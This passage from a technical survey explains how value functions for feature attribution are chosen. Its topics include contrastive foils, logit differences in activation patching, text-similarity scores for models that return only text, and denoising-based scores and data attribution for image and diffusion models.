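The distance between the evidence and the target word explains part of the variation. In "Craig explored that grocery store", the word "that" rules out "stores". When such a word comes immediately before the noun, ordinary gradient × input on GPT-2 scores 0.983 and the contrastive version scores 0.603. A method that always highlights the preceding word would do well on these sentences. When an adjective separates the two words, the ordinary version scores 0.354 and the contrastive version 0.482. In most cases, Yin and Neubig found that the foil helped more when the evidence was further from the target.

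They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students saw 4,000 examples in total, some with an explanation and some without.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
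| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The foil improved the students' guessing accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which is barely statistically significant. It had a much larger effect on how useful they found erasure, so perceived usefulness is a poor measure of the actual benefit.

### Choosing the foil

If a model gives a wrong answer, the right answer is the obvious foil, and for a multiple-choice question, the foil can be one of the listed alternatives. Otherwise, the analyst can use the runner-up under the complete input as the foil for every mask, which avoids the switching that affects the margin.

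Yin and Neubig chose half of the 20 word pairs in their user study from grammatical contrasts. They chose the other half using a confusion score, which measures how much probability GPT-2 gives to one word where the text has the other. They scored each pair in both directions and used the lower score, so a pair scored high only if each word was a plausible substitute for the other. This produced pairs such as "white" and "blue", and "wine" and "grape".

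The choice of foil may be less arbitrary than it seems, because many foils lead to similar explanations. Yin and Neubig took common words as targets, used the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items as foils for each, and grouped the foils by the explanations they produced over 500 sentences. With "he" as the target, one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". With "page", one group contained plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". An analyst could choose one foil from each group and get an explanation for each distinction, such as gender, number or meaning.

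Comparing an output with a foil can change which parts of the input an explanation highlights. When a translation model renders "it", referring to a vase, as the French "il", an explanation without a foil highlights the English word "vase". With the feminine "elle" as the foil, the explanation also highlights the French words "nouveau vase", which show the noun's gender.

An implausible foil can distort the result. Suppose removing a sentence raises the foil's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million and leaves the original answer at 0.9. The logit difference falls by 4.6, and the sentence gets a high score for suppressing an answer the model would almost never give anyway. Checking the foil's probability under the masks that contribute most to a score will reveal this problem.

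### Foils longer than one token

For a whole answer y and an alternative answer y′, the analyst can rescore both under each mask and take the log-ratio of their probabilities:

$$v(S) = \log p(y \mid x_S) - \log p(y' \mid x_S)$$

In the running example with sentences A, B and C, suppose the question asks who founded a clinic, and the original answer and the foil are the names of two women. C says that "she" founded it, A makes clear who "she" is, and B mentions both women. With invented probabilities for the foil, the values are:

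| Sentences kept | Original answer | Foil | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| A | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.10 |
| A, B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.08 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.89 |

The Shapley values are 1.49 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.94 for C. For the log-probability of the original answer they were 0.50, 2.11 and 4.19, so A moves from last to first. Most of what B and C contribute to the log-probability is evidence that the answer is one of these two names. That evidence cancels in the ratio, leaving the evidence for one woman over the other.

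Even the leave-one-out ranking changes, because the log-ratio also depends on the foil. A and C now tie at 2.89, because removing either one leaves the original answer no more likely than the foil.

For answers of more than one token, the analyst has to add up log-probabilities rather than raw logits, because the softmax denominators cancel only while the two answers share the same preceding text. Once the answers diverge, each has its own context and therefore a different denominator at every later step. Tokens that they share before that point contribute nothing to the ratio of the answers' probabilities, so a comparison between "Marie Curie" and "Marie Stopes" begins at the surname.

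The two answers don't need to have the same length. A long foil usually has a low probability, but this doesn't affect the attributions if the extra tokens lower the log-probability by the same amount under every mask. However, a longer foil has more tokens whose probabilities can change when a feature is missing, so an instruction about style may get a score partly because the answers differ in length.

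Dividing each log-probability by the length of its answer to correct for this also changes the relative weight of the two answers, and so can change how features rank for a single output. Suppose removing one feature lowers the log-probability of a 2-token answer by 2, and removing another raises that of a 10-token foil by 3. The second feature ranks higher in the log-ratio (3 against 2) but lower after the division (0.3 against 1).

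If one answer is the beginning of the other, the analyst should include the end-of-sequence token. Without it, the shorter answer is always at least as probable, and the ratio only measures how likely the model is to continue with the rest of the longer answer.

Jumelet avoids unequal lengths by comparing two verb forms only when each is a single token. RoBERTa, for instance, treats "confuse" as one token but splits "confuses" into "conf" and "uses". RoBERTa is a model that fills in blanks, and each blank holds only one token. Models that generate text from left to right don't have this restriction.

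### Logit differences inside the network

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models face the same choice of quantity. In activation patching, the features are parts of the network, such as attention heads or layers, and the researcher tests whether a part's activity on one prompt can restore the right answer on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure in three runs:

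1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activity of each part.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activity of one part with the stored version.

If the third run makes "Paris" more likely than the second did, the part carries information that matters for the answer. The increase can be measured as a change in the probability of "Paris" or in the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". Zhang and Nanda divide the change in logit difference by the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

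Where GPT-2 XL appeared to process facts depended on whether effects were measured by probability or logit difference. Using 145 pairs of prompts, Zhang and Nanda patched groups of five neighbouring layers at each token and divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing the subject with a similar one, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. When they added random noise to the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token would seem more important than the middle tokens under probability but less important under logit difference.

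Probability can also miss parts of the network that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found two attention heads in the model that make this answer less likely. In the corrupted prompts, the second "John" becomes "Mary", and the average probability of the original answer is only 0.03, so no head can lower it by more than that.

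Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects in probability, the threshold for a harmful head was about −0.027, so they missed one of the two harmful heads, which had an effect of −0.022. They detected both using logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer dropped to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability but could still detect them using logit difference.

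On this evidence, Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability. The missed heads are a good reason to avoid probability but a weaker reason to choose logit difference specifically, because log-probability has no lower limit either. When a probability falls from 0.03 to 0.008, it drops by only 0.022, but the log-probability drops by 1.32.

Their other argument does favour a difference. A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the model produce a name, but not choose between Mary and John. The logit difference excludes this head's effect, while the probability and raw logit of "Mary" may both include it. Whether to exclude it depends on which behaviour the researcher wants to explain. Zhang and Nanda also consider KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all tokens with those of the clean run. It can reflect a change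 that involves neither name, such as a shift towards "the", which the logit difference would miss.

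## Similarity scores when only text is available

Most of the value functions above require the model's probabilities or logits, and rescoring requires them for an output the analyst supplies. Many commercial models return only text, or give probabilities only for the text they generate. With these models, the analyst can still regenerate the answer and compare each new version with the original.

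### What commercial interfaces return

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, has that setting, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it.

Log-probabilities for newly generated text are rarely enough, because if a masked input leads to a different answer, they describe that answer and not the original. Some interfaces also list the most probable alternatives at each position, which can be enough for a one-word answer such as "True". For longer answers, Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a mask can make the original tokens too improbable to appear in the list. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also found that requests for two or more alternatives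 often failed on GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's older Completions interface could return log-probabilities for supplied text, but the model reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that interface as unsupported.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through OpenAI's software library, but the log-probability field in the response is always empty, according to the Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, warns that the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields, so a script may receive neither log-probabilities nor an error message. In an older post about Google, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a reply confirmed that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface didn't support log-probabilities. Google's own interface may differ.

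Open models can have the same problem when a hosting service runs them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used Llama 3 through a service that returned only text, and couldn't reliably get log-probabilities from DeepSeek-V3. An analyst who runs these models on their own hardware can rescore any output.

### Ways to compare two texts

Let r(S) be the text that the model writes from the features in S, and let s be a measure of similarity. The value function is

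$$v(S) = s\big(r(S),\, r(D)\big)$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where Beyoncé was born. The original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the sentence that mentions Houston, the model answers "Not in the context", which scores 0.01. If the mask cuts that sentence down to "Born in Houston", the model answers "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4, although it answers the question as well as the original does.

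Their MExGen framework includes five measures for this purpose. The simplest uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

BERTScore uses a language model to give each token a vector that reflects its context, then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Recall is the average similarity for the original's tokens, precision is the average for the new text's tokens, and the score is their harmonic mean.

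BARTScore uses a second language model. This model reads the new text, and the score is the average log-probability it gives to the tokens of the original output y:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\text{aux}}\big(y_t \mid r(S), y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

This is a form of rescoring, but the second model replaces the model being explained, and the new text replaces the masked input.

The fourth measure comes from a summarization example in the SHAP library. Monteiro Paes and colleagues examined its code and found that SHAP's rescoring wrapper does almost the same thing as BARTScore when the explained model returns only text. The wrapper gives the new text to a separate summarization model and returns that model's log-odds for the original tokens. A user could easily mistake these for the log-odds of the model being explained.

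The fifth measure uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The score is the log-odds that the new text follows from the original. The analyst can also estimate the probability that the original follows from the new text, then take the log-odds of the geometric mean of the two probabilities.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares the words in two responses without a neural network. It represents each response by its TF-IDF vector, which has one entry per word and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The value function is the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

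| Measure | What scores high | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Texts on the same subject in similar terms | A changed name, number or negation |
| BERTScore | Texts whose tokens have close counterparts | One wrong token in a long text |
| BARTScore and SHAP's version | Texts that help the second model predict the original wording | Extra claims in the new text |
| Entailment from original to new text | Texts that add nothing to the original | Missing details |
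| Entailment in both directions | Texts that imply each other | Whether a low score means contradiction or a change of subject |
| TF-IDF similarity | Texts with the same distinctive words | Word order and synonyms |

### Similar words with a different meaning

Suppose the original output is "Visitors may bring dogs into this park before 9 am". With plain word counts in place of TF-IDF weights, three possible new outputs have these cosine similarities:

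| New output | Similarity | Same rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors may bring dogs into this park before 6 am | 0.90 | No |
| Visitors may not bring dogs into this park before 9 am | 0.95 | No |
| Dogs are allowed in until 9 each morning | 0.22 | Yes |

The sentence with the opposite meaning scores highest, and the paraphrase scores lowest. If removing a feature changes the output to the second sentence, the feature gets a leave-one-out score of only 0.05, even though it determines whether dogs are allowed.

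BERTScore should capture more of the paraphrase, because it can match "allowed" with "may", but it can still give too little weight to a changed number. If "6" and "9" have a similarity of 0.8 and all the other tokens match perfectly, the score for the first sentence is 0.98. In an answer of 100 tokens, the same change would give 0.998.

An entailment model is better suited to negation, but the direction of the test matters. A rule that allows dogs before 9 also allows them before 6, so the first sentence follows from the original. The original doesn't follow from the first sentence, because a rule that allows dogs before 6 may not allow them at 8. If the entailment probabilities in these two directions are 0.98 and 0.10, testing only the first direction gives log-odds of 3.89, while testing both gives −0.79.

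### What regeneration explains

Rescoring measures how likely the original wording was, so it can treat a paraphrase as a large change. Regenerating the answer and comparing it with the original using a good similarity measure shows whether the meaning would have stayed the same.

In the running example, A, B and C are sentences about who founded a clinic. Suppose the model gives the original answer whenever it has both A and C. With C but not A it names the wrong woman, and without C it says that the context doesn't name the founder. An embedding model might give the wrong name a similarity of 0.9, because the rest of the answer is the same, and the admission of ignorance 0.3. The analyst could also use a simple rule that gives 1 if the answer names the right woman and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are:

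| Value function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.50 | 2.11 | 4.19 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.05 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Right name or not | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

B gets no credit from either text-based measure because it never changes what the model writes. A determines which woman the model names, but embedding similarity gives it only 7% of the total because the wrong answer is so similar to the right one. The rule gives A half the credit, the same share it gets from TextGenSHAP's votes.

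Regeneration also avoids the problem of the fixed prefix. If a sentence led the model to begin its answer in a certain way, masking that sentence allows the new answer to begin differently, and the sentence gets credit for every change that follows. But regeneration can exaggerate small effects, because a slight change in probability may result in a different first word and then a very different paragraph.

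### How TokenSHAP calculates its scores

TokenSHAP generates a response to every prompt with exactly one token removed, and to a random sample of prompts with other subsets of tokens removed. It then measures how similar each response is to the response to the full prompt. A token's score is the average similarity for prompts that include it minus the average for prompts that don't. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call this score an estimate of the Shapley value, but weighting all subsets equally gives the Banzhaf value instead, apart from a small difference if the empty prompt is left out.

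With no extra random masks, a token's TokenSHAP score is its leave-one-out score minus the average leave-one-out score of the other tokens. Suppose three tokens have leave-one-out scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Their TokenSHAP scores, before a final normalisation, are 0.45, −0.15 and −0.30. The ranking is the same as for leave-one-out, but the token with no effect gets a negative score. The published pseudo-code never draws the extra masks because it uses the smaller of two numbers where the description seems to require the larger, which is probably a misprint.

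Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. A good method should give these words less importance than the real ones. The difference in average importance was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a Llama 3 model rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so the gap of 0.017 suggests that a good part of these results is due to chance. The test is weak evidence for TokenSHAP, and it doesn't compare TF-IDF with any other similarity measure.

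### When the same input gives different answers

When a model samples its answers, their similarity to the original varies even if the input doesn't. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine which properties of the Shapley value survive this variation. Their value function is the embedding similarity between the new answer and the original. (They cite TokenSHAP as using the same one, although its paper specifies TF-IDF.)

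They consider three properties. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to v(D) − v(∅). Symmetry means that features with equal effects get equal scores, and the null-player property means that a feature with no effect gets zero. The table shows their results and the number of answers their formulas require for ten features.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Answers for ten features |
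|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answer at every use of a mask | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley values, one stored answer per mask | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three features | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The sliding-window method calculates Shapley values within each group of three neighbouring features while keeping all the others in the prompt, then averages each feature's scores over the groups.

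Efficiency fails without stored answers because the same mask appears in the calculations for several features. With two features, a and b, a's Shapley value includes ½v(a) and b's includes −½v(a). These terms normally cancel when the Shapley values are added. If the model writes two different answers from a alone, with similarities of 0.82 and 0.74, the sum is off by 0.04.

The results for symmetry and the null player are weaker than they look. Naudot and colleagues prove that a feature gets zero if adding it never changes the measured similarity. But when answers are random, the measured similarity will usually change a little even if the feature has no effect on the model. For example, if a prompt has three features and the similarity for each mask has a standard deviation of 0.05, chance alone gives a feature with no effect a leave-one-out score with a standard deviation of about 0.07,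 or a Shapley value with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

Storing one answer per mask makes the attributions add up exactly but doesn't remove this noise, since a second run with new answers would give different attributions. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model seem less random than it is in use. The alternative is to generate several answers per mask and average their similarities. They note that this doesn't restore efficiency if the answers are redrawn at each use. However, Shapley values are linear, so the errors average out to zero, and using n independent answers instead of one divides their standard deviation by √n.

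Noise can also make every feature look useful. Comparing the original answer with itself gives v(D) = 1, but new answers to the same complete input might have an average similarity to the original of only 0.9. Under leave-one-out, a feature with no effect would then score 0.1 on average. To avoid this, the analyst can generate several new answers from the complete input and use their average similarity to the original as v(D). The spread of these similarities also roughly indicates how large a score must be to distinguish it from noise.

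Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini lists of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, treating each symptom as a feature. They compared each method with Shapley values computed from newly generated answers. As the number of symptoms changed, Shapley values computed from stored answers agreed with this reference most consistently, while leave-one-out varied the most. The first result is unsurprising because the reference uses the same formula. The reference is also noisy, and the experiment covers only one model, so it mainly illustrates the theory.

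### The cost of writing new answers

A model can rescore a 200-token answer in one run because it already has all the tokens, while writing a new answer of that length takes 200 successive steps. Commercial prices reflect this difference. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

For 1,000 masked prompts of 2,000 tokens each, generating new 200-token answers would cost $30. If Astra allowed rescoring and OpenAI charged for the original answer as input, the cost would be $22. The difference is modest because the prompt is much longer than the answer. But Astra also produces reasoning tokens before it answers, and these are charged as output. With 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer, the cost of new answers rises to $80. Generating five answers per mask to reduce noise raises it to $400, without discounts for repeated prompts.

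Monteiro Paes and colleagues limit this computation by making the number of masks proportional to the number of text units. In early experiments, their surrogate method used ten masks per unit. It first scored whole sentences and then divided only the most important ones into phrases or words, so it didn't have to analyze most of a long document in detail.

### Does the attribution explain the wrong model?

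One objection to similarity scores is that they depend on two models. The explained model generates the new text, but the similarity model determines how much it differs from the original. Suppose a prompt includes an instruction to answer in French, and without it the model gives the same answer in English. An embedding model trained only on English may measure a large difference between the two answers, while a multilingual one may measure almost none. The instruction's score can therefore be high or low depending on the embedding model, even though the explained model's outputs are the same.

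If the similarity model scores every new answer 0.1 too low, including new answers to the complete input, the error cancels in the attributions, but errors that affect only some masks do not. For example, a measure whose score barely changes when a name changes will undervalue whichever sentence determines the name, as embedding similarity did with A.

An analyst can repeat the attribution with another measure, but agreement is only reassuring if the two measures work differently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the same summarization model for BARTScore and the measure from SHAP, so those two were likely to agree. Comparing the measures with the explained model's own probabilities is a harder test. Rankings from the five measures had average correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings from log-probability, though participants in a user study still preferred explanations based on BERTScore.

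The analyst can also easily test a similarity measure before using it by writing a paraphrase of the original answer, a version with one changed number and a version with a negation, then checking that the paraphrase scores highest. If no measure passes, a rule may work better. For a question with a short factual answer, the analyst can extract the name or number from each new answer and check whether it matches the original. Horovicz and Goldshmidt suggest having a language model make the comparison, which would suit longer answers but could add noise.

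Rescoring a closed model's output with a smaller open model, as RoPE-LIME does, also requires a second model. The open model has to respond to each mask as the closed model does, which is hard to verify without the closed model's probabilities. A similarity model only has to compare two finished texts, and the analyst can check its score by reading them.

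## Value functions for images

If a model takes an image as input and writes a sentence about it, the analyst can hide parts of the image and rescore the sentence, just as with masked text. If the model generates the image, there is usually no list of token probabilities to add up, so the analyst has to estimate the image's probability or compare finished images.

### Masking an image and rescoring the text

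Kang and colleagues gave LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B a photograph and asked "What is shown in this image?" The model generated "A dog playing with a basketball." They divided the photograph into a grid of 6 by 8 cells, masked cells by blurring them, and used the log-probability of the original answer as the value function. SHAP gave high scores to the cells showing the dog and the ball. Using SPEX, they also found that the dog and the ball together contributed more than the sum of their separate effects, while different parts of the dog were partly redundant.

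Kang and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the dog, the ball, and that the dog is playing with the ball. Their use of log-probability makes this conclusion more convincing. If the dog affected only the word "dog" and the ball only the word "basketball", the two effects would add up in log-probability but look like an interaction in probability. An interaction in log-probability must therefore come from something else, such as the word "playing", which may depend on both objects. However, this is only one photograph, and a blurred basketball is still visible as an orange patch, so the scores measure the effect of the ball's details more than the effect of its presence.

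### CLIP's contrastive loss

No model writes a caption in the experiment that Butler and colleagues describe as image captioning. They use 50 existing image-caption pairs from the MS-COCO dataset and CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors so that an image and its caption have similar vectors. The features are the 48 patches of the image and the words of its caption, for a total of 60 to 85 per pair. The value function is CLIP's contrastive loss, which measures how hard it is to match the image with its own caption among those of the other pairs.

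Let s_ab be the similarity between image a and caption b, multiplied by a constant that CLIP learns in training. In its usual form, the loss for pair a is

$$L_a = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{aa}}}{\sum_b e^{s_{ab}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{aa}}}{\sum_b e^{s_{ba}}}\right]$$

The first term is the log-probability of picking the right caption for the image, and the second is the log-probability of picking the right image for the caption. The loss rises as the match gets worse, so features that support the match get negative scores.

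The other pairs in the pool can change the scores. Suppose masking a caption word lowers the similarity to the image from 30 to 27. If the only other caption has a similarity of 25, the negative of the first log-probability rises by 0.12. If the other caption has a similarity of 29, it rises by 1.81. For example, the word "dog" matters more when the pool includes a similar scene with a cat. An attribution for this loss is therefore incomplete without a description of the pool.

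Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX explained the loss about five times faster than SPEX at comparable faithfulness. Their results show that patches and words interact in CLIP's matching, but some of these interactions may come from the softmax in the loss. Repeating the analysis with the plain similarity s_aa would remove the influence of the other pairs.

### Why a diffusion model has no simple log-probability

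Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, the computer adds random noise to an image x and a network learns to predict that noise. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, write the noisy image as

$$x_\alpha = \sqrt{\sigma(\alpha)}\,x + \sqrt{\sigma(-\alpha)}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is the noise, σ is the sigmoid function, and α sets the balance between image and noise. The image ranges from almost all noise at low α to almost clean at high α. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

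A language model reaches a given sentence by only one sequence of tokens, so its probability is a single product. A diffusion model can reach the same picture through countless sequences of noisy images, and an exact calculation would have to add up all of them. The training objective offers a way round this. If a network can predict the noise in an image accurately, the image must resemble what the network has learned to expect. For the best possible noise predictor, written ε̂, Kong and colleagues give an exact relationship:

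$$-\log p(x) = \frac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha)\rVert^2\big]\,d\alpha + \text{const}$$

A real network is not the best possible predictor, so its error gives only an estimate. A related formula that weights the error differently at each noise level gives an upper bound on −log p(x). The constant is the same for every prompt, so it cancels in the attributions.

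For images, p is a density because image values are continuous, so p can be larger than 1. An analyst can compare log-densities, but the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)) have no meaning.

The estimate also takes a lot of compute. Each noise level requires a run of the network, and researchers typically sample ten to a thousand levels, while generating a new picture may take only 50 steps. So although rescoring text takes much less compute than regenerating it, rescoring an image with a diffusion model can take more.

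### The effect of one word on the denoising error

To score a prompt word y, Kong and colleagues compare the network's error with and without it, while the rest of the prompt, c, stays in place:

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid y, c)}{p(x \mid c)} = \frac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha \mid c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha \mid y, c)\rVert^2\big]\,d\alpha$$

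This is the word's leave-one-out score for the log-probability of the picture. It is positive if the word helps the network separate the picture from the noise.

A word's score depends on how likely the picture's content was without that word. Suppose a model given the prompt "a car in snow" draws a red car one time in ten, and adding "red" changes only the colour. Any particular picture of a red car then becomes ten times as probable, so "red" scores log 10, or 2.3, however many pixels the car covers. A word that the rest of the prompt already implies scores close to zero. Kong and colleagues found that "airplane" contributed almost nothing when the prompt also contained "turboprop".

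The difference between two noisy errors varies a lot from sample to sample, so Kong and colleagues also use a second formula:

$$i^o = \frac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\lVert \hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha \mid c) - \hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha \mid y, c)\rVert^2\big]\,d\alpha$$

For the best possible predictor, the two formulas have the same average over many images and prompts, but they can differ for a single picture. If the true noise at one pixel is 1.0 and the word changes the prediction from 0.6 to 0.9, the squared error falls by 0.15. If the word changes the prediction to 0.3 instead, the squared error rises by 0.33. The second formula uses the squared change in the prediction, which is 0.09 in both cases, so it measures how strongly a word affects the prediction but not whether the word makes the picture more or less probable.

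Both formulas are sums over pixels, so each word's score can also be drawn as a map over the picture, much as a text's log-probability can be broken down by output token. With Stable Diffusion, the units are cells of a compressed version of the image instead of pixels. *DiffusionPID* (2024), a follow-up method, measures how much of the information about each pixel two prompt words share.

### How well the denoising score works

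Kong and colleagues tested the second formula as a way to match images with captions. In each test, the model had to pick the true caption over versions with the words rearranged. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Score | Attributes | Relations | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity from OpenCLIP | 64.6 | 51.4 | 32.8 | 40.5 |
| Denoising error alone | 62.9 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 33.2 |
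| Second formula | 72.0 | 69.1 | 40.1 | 49.3 |

The second formula did best on all four sets. Its advantage over the denoising error alone can't come from subtracting the error without a caption, because that shifts the score of every caption equally for a given image. It more likely comes from lower variance or a different weighting of noise levels.

They also tested whether the scores predict how much an image changes when a word is left out of the prompt. They converted real photographs into noise with a reversible procedure, regenerated them with one word omitted, and measured the pixel distance from the original. Across images, the denoising score predicted the size of the change much better than the model's attention to the word did. Words with low scores reliably made little difference. For example, "bed" had a low score in a prompt about a woman in a hospital, and omitting it had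 no effect. High scores were less informative because omitting some words changed the whole picture, and in those cases neither the score nor attention predicted which pixels would change.

Attention outlined objects slightly better than the denoising score did, with an average overlap with the true outline of 35.4% against 33.6%. A combination of the two reached 42.8%. The denoising score is highest for the details that depend most on the word, such as a horse's face. A good attribution doesn't have to cover the whole horse, so this result is weak evidence about faithfulness.

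One complication is that people rarely sample from the distribution that these formulas describe. Image generators commonly use guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt:

$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha) + w\,\big[\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid \text{prompt}) - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha)\big]$$

At a guidance scale of w = 1, the guided prediction equals the ordinary one, but a typical setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. A word with a small effect on the ordinary prediction can then visibly change the picture, and a likelihood computed without guidance may underestimate the word's effect.

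### Comparing pictures of a red car in snow

An analyst who has only the finished pictures can mask part of the prompt, generate a new picture and compare it with the original. Both pictures should use the same random seed, because the seed determines the initial noise. With different seeds, even the same prompt can produce completely different layouts, so the comparison would mostly measure the effect of the seed. If the sampler adds no further randomness, a fixed seed also makes the complete prompt reproduce the original picture exactly, which avoids the noise that affects regenerated text. Attributions computed with one seed apply only to that seed, so an analyst who wants the prompt's usual effect has to average over several seeds.

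Suppose the prompt is "a red car in snow" and the car fills 15% of the picture. Without "red", the model draws a grey car of the same shape. Without "car", it draws a red barn that fills 40% of the picture, including the area where the car was. Without "in snow", it draws the same car on a dark road. The table gives leave-one-out scores for five value functions. The pixel distances are calculated from plausible colours, and the other scores are invented.

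| Value function | "red" | "car" | "in snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original picture | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Negative pixel distance to the original | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CLIP similarity to the original picture | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CLIP similarity to the full prompt | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Classifier's log-odds for "car" | 0 | 8 | −1 |

Pixel distance gives more weight to "in snow" because the background covers most of the picture. It is also large for changes most people would consider unimportant. If the model kept the red car but moved it to another part of the snow, the distance would be about 0.39, more than six times the distance produced by turning the car grey.

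Similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two pictures depends less on area and position and more on what the pictures show. One weakness, shared with embedding similarity for text, is that a change of colour or number may barely affect it.

Similarity to the prompt measures whether the picture still shows what the user asked for. It doesn't depend on the original picture, so a different red car in a different snowy street can score just as well. The analyst has to compare every picture with the full prompt, not with the masked prompt that produced it. Otherwise a grey car would get full marks for "a car in snow", and "red" would get no credit. CLIP is also unreliable at matching words to the objects they describe. OpenCLIP, an open version, chose the right caption in only 51.4% of the tests of relations above, where guessing would give 50%. If a prompt asks for a red car beside a blue house,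 a picture with the colours swapped might score almost as well as a correct one.

A classifier is best for an analyst who cares about one object. In the example, it gives "car" all the positive credit and "in snow" a negative score, because snow covers part of the car and makes it slightly harder to recognise. An analyst who wants to know why the model drew a car rather than a truck could similarly use the difference between the "car" and "truck" logits. The classifier must recognise drawings and unusual styles as well as photographs, or the attributions will partly reflect its mistakes.

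Of the five, only the log-probability needs access to the network. Kong and colleagues suggest that their method may suit models behind a commercial interface because it doesn't depend on the network's design. But it needs the network's noise predictions for an image the analyst supplies, and a service that returns only finished pictures doesn't provide them.

### Images made of tokens

Some image generators produce tokens one at a time, as language models do. OpenAI's first DALL·E model, from 2021, generates an image as 1,024 tokens, one for each cell of a 32 by 32 grid, and a separate network turns the tokens into pixels. An analyst with access to such a model can rescore the original tokens under a masked prompt and add up their log-probabilities, as for text.

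As in text, the fixed prefix causes most of the credit for "red" to go to the patch where the colour first appears. In a sum over all 1,024 tokens, small changes across the background can outweigh a large change in a few tokens, so an analyst interested in the car may want to sum over only the tokens that cover it.

### Tracing a picture to its training images

The features can also be training images, as in the CIFAR-10 study by Butler and colleagues. For an image generator, v(S) describes how a model trained on the images in S treats a particular picture. Artists and copyright owners have an interest in the result.

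Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, use the average error in predicting the noise as the value function:

$$L_{\text{Simple}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction and t is the step in the noising process. Training a new model for every mask takes too much compute for everyday use, so the starting point is TRAK, a method that estimates each training image's influence from gradients with respect to the model's weights. Roughly, a training image gets a high score if its gradient is similar to the picture's.

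To test the attributions, Zheng and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they added up the attributions of its images and compared the total with the picture's actual L_Simple. The rank correlation between the two, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is 100% for a perfect ranking of the subsets and about zero for a useless one.

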